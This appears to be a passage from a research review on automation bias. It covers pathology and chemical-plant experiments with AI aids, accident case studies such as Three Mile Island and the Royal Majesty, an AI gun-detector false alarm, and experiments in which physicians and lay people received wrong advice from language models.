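Ten hand-picked cases can show how much harm a misleading prediction does (L in the calculation above), but they are little help in estimating how often such predictions will occur on a particular ward (q). To estimate q, a hospital needs the algorithm's record on a large, ordinary sample of its own patients. The conventional evaluation that Morey and colleagues criticise provides this well, so a hospital would need both kinds of evaluation.

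### Pathologists who moved towards the AI's estimate

An aid can pull a person's judgement towards its own answer without changing their decision, though even a small pull can sometimes change it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It has the same design as the earlier pathology experiment, in which experts estimated tumour-cell percentages alone and then with AI, but it examines automation bias and anchoring instead of confirmation bias.

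To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led the expert to switch from the wrong side to the correct one.

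The AI was involved in slightly more harmful reversals than helpful ones, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The same experts' estimates still became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A laboratory that tracked only the average error would record a clear success, even if its decisions about which samples to sequence had not improved.

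The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert had been wrong from the start. It therefore does not show how often experts who were initially right changed their minds when the AI was wrong, and it can't be compared with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. Experts would probably have made some reversals in both directions without the AI, but the experiment had no unaided second round to measure how many.

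Anchoring can occur whether or not an estimate crosses the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%. If the true figure is 22%, that shift is automation bias as well as anchoring, because it crosses the threshold. An expert who moved from 60% towards 80% would be just as anchored but would make the same decision as before.

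A weight of 0.44, which means moving 44% of the way towards the AI's estimate, can be reasonable. The researchers cite a view that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. They also cite a finding that people usually move only about 30%. Their better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, although they moved less. The experts could evidently recognise a poor estimate to some extent, but not well enough to disregard it.

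The countdown again led the experts to give the AI slightly more weight, 0.48 compared with 0.41 without it. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With so few cases and errors that varied so widely, the difference could also be due to chance.

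More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of professional experience, although only two participants had less than five years. This is compatible with the statement by Morey and colleagues that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, because giving less weight to all advice does not make an expert better at telling good advice from bad.

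Rosbach and colleagues say that experienced staff may make too little use of accurate advice. They also describe the pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Under-reliance and over-reliance can therefore occur in the same small group using the same tool on the same images.

### A decision aid in a simulated chemical plant

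Control-room software can show the operator a score, and it can also recommend which valve to adjust. A group of researchers in Ireland, Italy, Austria and Denmark tested an aid that makes such recommendations in a simulated plant that produces formaldehyde from methanol. They have published several papers that appear to draw on a single experiment, so agreement between the papers is not replication.

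Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the full design in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had 80 possible alarms, all displayed in one colour, and a paper booklet of procedures. The second used the same booklet but saw alarms coloured by priority. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had these plus a box with suggestions from an AI system.

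The system in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) based its suggestions on a probability model of the plant, built largely from the physical equations of the process. It compared the readings with what they should have been, identified the fault that best explained the difference, and projected the plant's state minute by minute for the next ten minutes. It then chose the action with the best expected outcome.

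Because this model worked with ranges of values, a second component, trained by trial and error, proposed an exact setting. The system used that setting only if it fell inside the model's recommended range. When the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, for example, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second component proposed 5.6.

Every participant faced three faults. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simulator's records for 87 of the participants. The table compares the group that had AI suggestions with the group that had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI suggestions.

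| Fault | Statistically clear effects of adding AI suggestions |
|---|---|
| Pressure control on the methanol tank fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
| Main nitrogen supply fails and the backup starts slowly | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate pump setting, fewer alarms, less serious consequences |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged |

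The gains on the first two faults are too consistent to be chance, but they are mainly gains in speed. Even the rating of overall performance on these faults was based on how quickly the participant restored the tank's pressure. The share of participants who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that the panel gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. Timing started with the fault, so participants with the AI had a head start, and the experiment can't separate the value of an earlier warning from the value of better instructions.

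The third fault was the hardest. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field operator could fix it. Help would have been most valuable here, but the AI made almost no measurable difference. Only the simplest change in support, colouring the alarms by priority, was associated with fewer failures on this fault. That result could be due to chance, because the researchers ran 31 statistical tests on that pair of groups, and one or two would be expected to look significant by luck.

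### Workload and awareness of the plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their abstract that the aid can reduce mental workload but also reduce situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. They analysed 48 participants, 25 of whom had the AI. The results support this trade-off less firmly than the abstract suggests.

Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire with six scales. The overall score did not differ between the groups, and only frustration was lower with the AI. Heart rates were also somewhat lower, but the difference was borderline significant. Participants with the AI may have been calmer, which is useful in a control room, but they did not report an easier task.

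The groups rated their own situation awareness similarly after each scenario, but the group with the AI scored worse on questions that researchers asked during the task. Such questions are usually more informative than self-ratings, since people who have lost track of a situation may not know it.

But the two groups got different questions. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm needed attention first and why, while those with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that the first question usually came around the sixth minute, but as early as the second for the AI group. People who had spent less time with a fault would probably know less about it. A loss of awareness would fit the meta-analysis that Wickens presented,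 in which awareness declined as automation took over more of the work, but this experiment adds little support for that finding.

### Operators who ignored good advice

The paper on lessons learnt also reports that many participants in the AI group worked from the on-screen procedures instead of following the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they saw that they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Several did not immediately notice that a suggestion had appeared.

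Others tried to follow the AI and the procedure at once. The AI's steps were similar to the procedure's but shorter and adapted to the situation, so the two did not match line by line. Some participants took the mismatch for a conflict, became confused, and stopped using the AI. This was under-reliance, because the AI's suggestions were generally sound and were associated with faster recovery. It probably made the AI's average benefit look smaller than it would have if everyone had used it. Amazu and colleagues do not report how many participants behaved in each way.

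Distrust of machines does not fully explain this. In the third scenario, a human supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none of them managed to. They kept responding to the latest alarm from anywhere in the plant. Advice competes for attention with everything else on the screen, and the plant's suggestion box often failed to get the attention that the nurses' solid red bar did.

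### The missing test of wrong advice in the plant

The formaldehyde experiment compared kinds of support, but no group received deliberately wrong suggestions. It therefore estimates how much a working aid helps and doesn't measure how much a misleading one harms. If the results from the nurses apply here, the harm could be larger than the benefit.

It also doesn't show what professional operators would do. The Halden study used licensed nuclear crews, but they had no system suggesting a diagnosis. Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which an aid for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant reduced errors and decision time. The participants in that experiment were graduate students acting as operators.

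An experimenter could use the simulator to find out. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the AI system first diagnoses a faulty control valve. About ten seconds later, when the readings still don't fit, it changes the diagnosis to a supply failure. The experimenter would only have to block that correction and leave the first diagnosis on the screen.

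## What accidents show about misplaced trust in alerts and indicators

Accidents show professional operators acting on wrong indications with a great deal at stake, which the formaldehyde experiment did not. But they have no comparison group of people who faced the same events without the aid, so an investigator who suspects automation bias has to work out what the crew would probably have done with a better indicator or better training.

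### When an accident counts as automation bias

Under the condition that Jovchevski and colleagues set, a bad decision that follows a wrong indication counts as automation bias only if the operator also had contrary evidence within reach. An investigator therefore has to establish what the system displayed, whether it was wrong, and what else the operator could have seen or heard at the time. It also helps to know when the operator gave up the mistaken belief. If one look at another instrument was enough to correct it, the evidence was easy to get and read, and the question is why nobody looked earlier.

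It is harder to decide whether automation bias explains the outcome better than poor design, training or procedure does. One test is to ask whether most crews with similar experience would have made the same mistake with the same panel and instructions. If so, the panel and instructions are the better explanation, and retraining one crew will not prevent the next accident. Another test is to ask whether the accident would still have happened if one factor had been different and everything else the same. The answer can be no for several factors, so an accident can result from both bias and bad design.

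### Three Mile Island: the light and the valve

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

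The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. Pressure was falling, as it would with an open valve. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and the operators feared that the whole system was filling with water. An emergency system had automatically started pumping in 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and the operators cut the flow to less than 100. This left much of the reactor core without water for long periods and severely damaged it.

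Automation bias accounts for part of this, since the operators kept believing what they took the light to mean while the pressure contradicted it. But the light correctly showed the command sent to the valve. An operator who knows this and still assumes that the valve is shut gives the light too much weight, while one who never learned it has misunderstood the instrument, a problem that a sensor on the valve itself would solve. The Commission's other findings suggest that the operators lacked knowledge they should have had. The Commission judged their training deficient, and the written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed a second valve, called the block valve.

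The control room also made contrary evidence hard to find. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Even on ordinary days, a lit alarm conveyed very little because at least 52 were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

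The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency water. Trust in the light therefore did not cause the worst damage by itself. The operators also overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly when they cut back the water. They trusted the light too much and the safety system too little, so a general instruction to trust machines less might have made things worse.

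A roughly comparable incident had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency water. There were no serious consequences, because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Crews at both plants made the same mistake with the water, which suggests that the cause was what the industry had taught them. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official and a Tennessee Valley Authority engineer had each identified the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but no one passed the warning on to the plants' operators.

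### The Royal Majesty: two checks that used the same position

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a stronger case of automation bias, because its officers had contrary evidence for hours and understood their instruments reasonably well. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, at 10.25 pm on 10 June 1995, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

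The ship had left Bermuda the day before. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS receiver's antenna cable separated, according to a safety letter from the NTSB. The receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not detect sideways drift, and wind and sea pushed the ship west-south-west for the rest of the voyage. The receiver chirped for one second in total, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them.

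The autopilot had a check that should have caught a bad position. According to another NTSB letter, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too, so the check compared two estimates that could be wrong in the same way. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the mark.

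The officers' own checks had the same weakness. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour from the GPS. When the captain visited the bridge, he looked at that chart and at a radar display with the planned route drawn over it, and both put the ship on course because both used the GPS position. The bridge had an independent receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. Other evidence came from outside the ship:

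| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6.45 to 7.20 pm | A radar target appears about where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be | The chief officer accepts it as the buoy, although glare on the water prevents him from seeing it |
| About 8.30 pm | A lookout reports a yellow light, and then both lookouts report high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing and does not tell the captain |
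| 8.42 pm | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship, intending to warn it that it is in an unusual place | The caller does not get the warning across |
| By 9.45 pm | The second officer has not seen the next buoy | He tells the captain that he has seen it |
| After 10.10 pm | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 10.20 pm | The ship swerves unexpectedly | The second officer switches to manual steering, and the captain runs to the bridge |

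The red lights probably came from radio towers on Nantucket, which are about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible there. The second officer later explained that he had reported seeing the buoy because the GPS put the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He had noticed that the buoy was missing and used the automated position to explain its absence, which is the strong form of automation bias. The chief officer identified a real radar target as the object the system had led him to expect, an error that resembles the one students made in the life-support experiment.

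The chief officer said that he compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the two positions should have been about 14 miles apart by 5 pm. After the grounding, the Loran-C gave the ship's true position. The chief officer may have misread the receiver or remembered a comparison from another day.

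Within about five minutes of the swerve, the captain switched on a second radar, set it to a range of 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. The check took a few seconds and corrected a mistaken belief about the ship's position that had lasted for more than 30 hours. The second officer had reduced his own radar to a six-mile range earlier in the evening. The captain ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

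The NTSB listed as probable causes the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the bridge's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The design faults mattered even if every other factor stayed the same. The receiver had a switch that could trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one, and an alarm in the first hour would almost certainly have prevented the grounding. The company that made the autopilot had been told to expect Loran-C as the backup for lost GPS data and did not know that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning.

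Training is a weaker explanation for the individual mistakes. The second officer had joined the company less than six weeks earlier, but the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on this bridge and still accepted the wrong buoy. The design explains why nobody noticed when the position went wrong, and automation bias best explains why the officers didn't correct it after the lookouts and the missing buoy gave them reason to doubt it. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) drafted a formal causal analysis of the grounding, based on the NTSB's report rather than a separate investigation.

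### The Patriot shootings: little to check against

The officers on the Royal Majesty could have looked at another radar, but crews of the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, had much less information to work with during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

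The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its inquiry into the system's performance. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when people have little time to decide. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemies performed very badly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and might have told them to hold fire.

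The system indicated a threat, and the crews evidently believed it or did not stop the system. They could hardly have changed their minds in time, because a missile in flight leaves only seconds. But it is doubtful that the usual condition for automation bias was met, since a sceptical operator had few independent sources to consult. The full report is classified, according to SpaceNews, so outsiders cannot easily establish what each crew saw.

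The crews' commanders had one reason for doubt. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises. An aircraft that fails to identify itself as friendly is therefore only weakly suspect. Suppose that 80% of friendly aircraft identify themselves, that no enemy does, and that friendly aircraft outnumber enemies by 1,000 to one. Silence makes an aircraft five times as likely to be an enemy, but the probability is still only about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and a Patriot also uses a target's flight path to classify it, but the example shows why a battery surrounded by friendly aircraft needs more evidence than a missing reply to classify a target as an enemy.

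Poor identification equipment, missing data links and the operating rules therefore explain the shootings better than any crew's bias. If the crews did have automation bias, the Army had taught it to them. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army briefing recommended operating the system manually, which would let the crew decide but wouldn't give them better information. A psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s found that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve, according to an account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017).

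### The Vincennes: correct data about the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis, the ship's advanced radar and weapons system, had not malfunctioned, as early critics had suspected it had.

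The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports the investigation's finding that the crew misinterpreted what the ship's Aegis system showed about the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing. The newspaper's earlier article *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* cites a Pentagon official who said that Aegis had worked well and that the ship's computer records showed the aircraft climbing. The data about the airliner were therefore correct, and the crew would have done better to give them more weight.

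The crew misread the data, but the captain, Will Rogers, also asked about one aircraft and received accurate information about another. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and Rogers asked for an update on number 4474. He was told, correctly, that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer had by then given the airliner a different number, taken from another ship's radar, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet.

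This makes the error partly one of design, because a system that can move a label from one aircraft to another during an engagement makes the mistake more likely, even if every measurement is right. The error also fits the fixation seen in the flight-planning and nuclear studies, since a crew that already feared an attack had less reason to question a report of a descending aircraft. Automation bias is a poor description of the crew's mistake, because the automated record contradicted what they believed.

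Reading the record correctly might not have changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, after a superior had given permission. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe adds that the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" even if a crewman had not wrongly reported a military identification signal. Crowe was defending his own service, and another of his statements weakens his argument. He said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have been some of that evidence.

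The clearest sign of misplaced trust in automation came from another ship, the USS Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing gradually, detected none of the electronic signals of an F-14, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not broadcast this because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes, whose display he could not see, gave its crew a better picture. He gave his own evidence too little weight, and his silence deprived Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, of an independent check.

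The Secretary of Defense approved the findings of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and ordered that an administrative censure recommended during the process be withdrawn. The inquiry thus identified serious human errors without punishing anyone for them, so a lack of punishment after an accident does not show that the operators' errors were unimportant.

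### An AI gun detector and a bag of crisps

An alert can cause harm even after people have checked it and correctly rejected it, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's AI system, which scans the school's cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed.

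In *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company's staff verified and forwarded it within seconds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7.04 pm. By 7.06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police officer assigned to school safety had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter, because only the safety department was supposed to call the police. Other staff received alerts only for their information.

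The school's principal, who had also received the alert, contacted the police officer assigned to the school at 7.17. That officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers with guns drawn ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

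Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained its administrators in person but had no attendance records to prove it.

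The principal's message described the object as something that "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. Passing on a doubtful alert can be reasonable when missing a gun could lead to deaths. But her doubt did not reach the patrol officers, who were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. A lawsuit filed by four students in November 2026 alleges that the officers had the image and did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

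Poor procedure and communication explain the armed response better than trust in the AI does. Automation bias may have affected the Omnilert employee who approved the image, since the software had already labelled it a possible gun, but nobody knows how the employee would have judged it without the label. Three reviewers in the school district rejected the same kind of alert within two minutes. After that, the outcome depended on a cancellation message that was easy to miss and a second route to the police that was outside the intended procedure.

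The alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. A principal who read that as the chance of a dangerous person with a gun would have been badly wrong, because the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the rest as false positives. That may overstate the error rate, because a correct detection of a police officer's own gun would not require a call either.

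The software need not be crude for nearly all its alerts to be false, because guns at schools are so rare. The students' lawyer says the system produces 12 false positives a day in the county, and the Inspector General counted about 9,500 cameras. If both numbers are right, each camera gives a false alarm only about once every two years on average.

### Lawsuits in 2026 over alerts that went unheeded or never came

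The prominent cases of 2026 are harder to use as evidence because the facts come mainly from lawsuits. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, families sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claiming that it negligently failed to alert the authorities after the shooter's account was flagged for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that thirty more complaints followed in September.

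If the claim is correct, the error was doing too little about a true alert, which is the opposite of what happened at Kenwood. Even then, to judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many accounts receive such a flag and how many of their owners go on to attack anyone. A company that reported every flagged account might send police to many people who posed no danger.

Another 2026 lawsuit concerns a gun detection system that gave no alert. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria while an Omnilert system was running. The gun was not visible from the cameras' positions, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). An injured student sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it had overstated what the product could do, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student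 injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

This was an error of omission only if someone took the lack of an alert to mean that nobody was armed. Neither report describes a guard or teacher doing so that morning. But the school had no metal detectors. If officials had decided that cameras made them unnecessary, they misplaced their trust long before the shooting, and an inquiry that interviewed only the people on duty would miss that decision.

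### Hindsight

Investigators know how the accident ended, which makes some evidence look more obvious than it was at the time. This effect is called hindsight bias. The table of evidence on the Royal Majesty takes a minute to read, and every row points to the same conclusion, but a yellow light at sea, for example, is not alarming in itself. The second officer encountered most of those events over about two hours, mixed with traffic, routine reports, and a chart and radar map that both showed the ship on course.

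Some evidence was plainly abnormal even to people who did not yet know the outcome. The missing buoy is an example, because the second officer had seen buoys on earlier trips and felt the need to explain why this one had not appeared. In other accidents, investigators can ask whether the operators noticed something odd before the outcome was known, or whether only the investigators did.

Documents written before an accident are even better evidence, because hindsight about that accident can't have shaped them. More than a year before Three Mile Island, the Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the Davis-Besse failure could well have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. Before the war, the Army's exercises had shown that the Patriot was weak at identifying aircraft. But hindsight may still affect which warnings people remember, since few go back to count the memos about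 dangers that never materialised.

Operators also give their accounts after the event, when they have jobs and reputations to protect. Only the Royal Majesty's second officer could have said whether he answered the fishing boats' radio call, but nobody asked him about the radio at the official hearing. The company later dismissed him, he was no longer in the United States, and the NTSB could not determine whether he had answered.

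### The accidents that didn't happen

Inquiries follow failures, so there is usually no investigation when a crew correctly follows an alert. When a crew wrongly distrusts an alert but avoids an accident, nobody may notice. Suppose that 10,000 voyages without GPS would produce 20 groundings, and that the same voyages with GPS produce five, all because officers trusted a wrong position. Someone who read the five accident reports would find over-reliance in every one and might conclude that GPS makes ships less safe, because the 15 groundings that GPS prevented would leave no reports.

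The other cases also lack the evidence needed to weigh benefits against harms. The Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but we can't weigh the system's automatic operation against the three deaths it contributed to without knowing how many lives this saved. Baltimore County said in its statement that Omnilert had captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but gave no details. Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI has prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. This doesn't show that the technology has no benefit, because a prevented shooting is hard to recognise.

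Near misses fill part of the gap when someone investigates them, as happened with Davis-Besse, where the event caused no serious harm. Kenwood is unusual because the Inspector General also recorded how many alerts the district had received. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that police went to another county school, Parkville High, after an alert a few weeks later and found no weapon. Two such incidents among thousands of alerts would be a low rate, although there may have been others that never reached the news.

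To find out whether its staff trusted the system too much, a district would need to record every alert, what each reviewer decided and what the object turned out to be. It could then compare the false alerts that reviewers approved with the real weapons they dismissed. It would also need to mix in some images the software had not flagged, without telling reviewers which ones were flagged, to measure how often the flag itself changes a reviewer's decision.

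## Experiments with wrong advice from language models

The AI gun detector at Kenwood High School gave its reviewers a flagged image without an explanation. An LLM can explain its answer. When the answer is wrong, a physician who reads the explanation may spot a step that doesn't fit the patient. But the explanation may also account for the symptoms so plausibly that the physician stops looking for another diagnosis. In recent experiments, LLM explanations made it harder for lay people to reject wrong advice. The evidence on physicians is less clear, partly because the experiments measured different things.

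### Physicians given planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI use, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

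Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the scoring in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, the final choice and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the final diagnosis alone were 18.3 points lower with the planted errors, also after adjustment.

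These averages understate the effect of each error, because three of the six cases contained none. If the planted errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on participants who did not consult it, they lowered the scores of those who did by closer to 40 points per flawed case. Both estimates are rough, because a physician who noticed one error might then have distrusted good advice.

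The training did not fully protect these physicians, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped. It also can't show how they would have scored without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and suggests that the benefit may be larger for physicians with AI training. Unaided physicians in Qazi's trial might therefore have scored anywhere from well below 73% to close to 85%.

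### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the drop resembles the effect of any inaccurate information. A colleague's mistaken opinion can also lead a physician to the wrong diagnosis, but that isn't automation bias. The trial can't resolve this objection, because all 44 physicians had advice from the same source. Adding a group without advice would show whether the flawed advice was worse than none, but it wouldn't resolve the objection either.

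The necessary control group would receive the same recommendations word for word, including the planted errors, but would believe that a human consultant had written them. Suppose an error lowers physicians' scores by 28 points when they attribute it to ChatGPT. If the drop is also 28 points when they attribute it to a consultant, the bad advice explains all of it, regardless of the supposed source. If the drop is 15, the other 13 points come from the extra weight physicians give to the machine. The remedy depends on which is true, because a warning about AI would do little for a physician who believes any confident adviser.

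In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a related comparison with lay people. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser, who was either another participant or GPT-5. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. When the adviser argued for a false answer, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 63% of the time, while human advisers did so 33% of the time.

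This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the human and AI advisers also wrote different messages. GPT-5's were about four times as long, and the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the person they were advising. A specialist might have done much better. The label itself seems to matter little, because the people who mistook their human adviser for an AI, about half of those with a human adviser, were persuaded about as often as those who didn't (51% versus 47%). If that holds for physicians, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that bad information causes the harm, but an LLM may be unusually good at presenting it.

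Another of Jones's experiments used the same source throughout and varied only whether the advice came with arguments. GPT-4.5 advised 420 psychology students. The last question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and GPT-4.5 always gave a wrong answer to it. A one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" changed the student's answer 17% of the time, while a conversation changed it 42% of the time.

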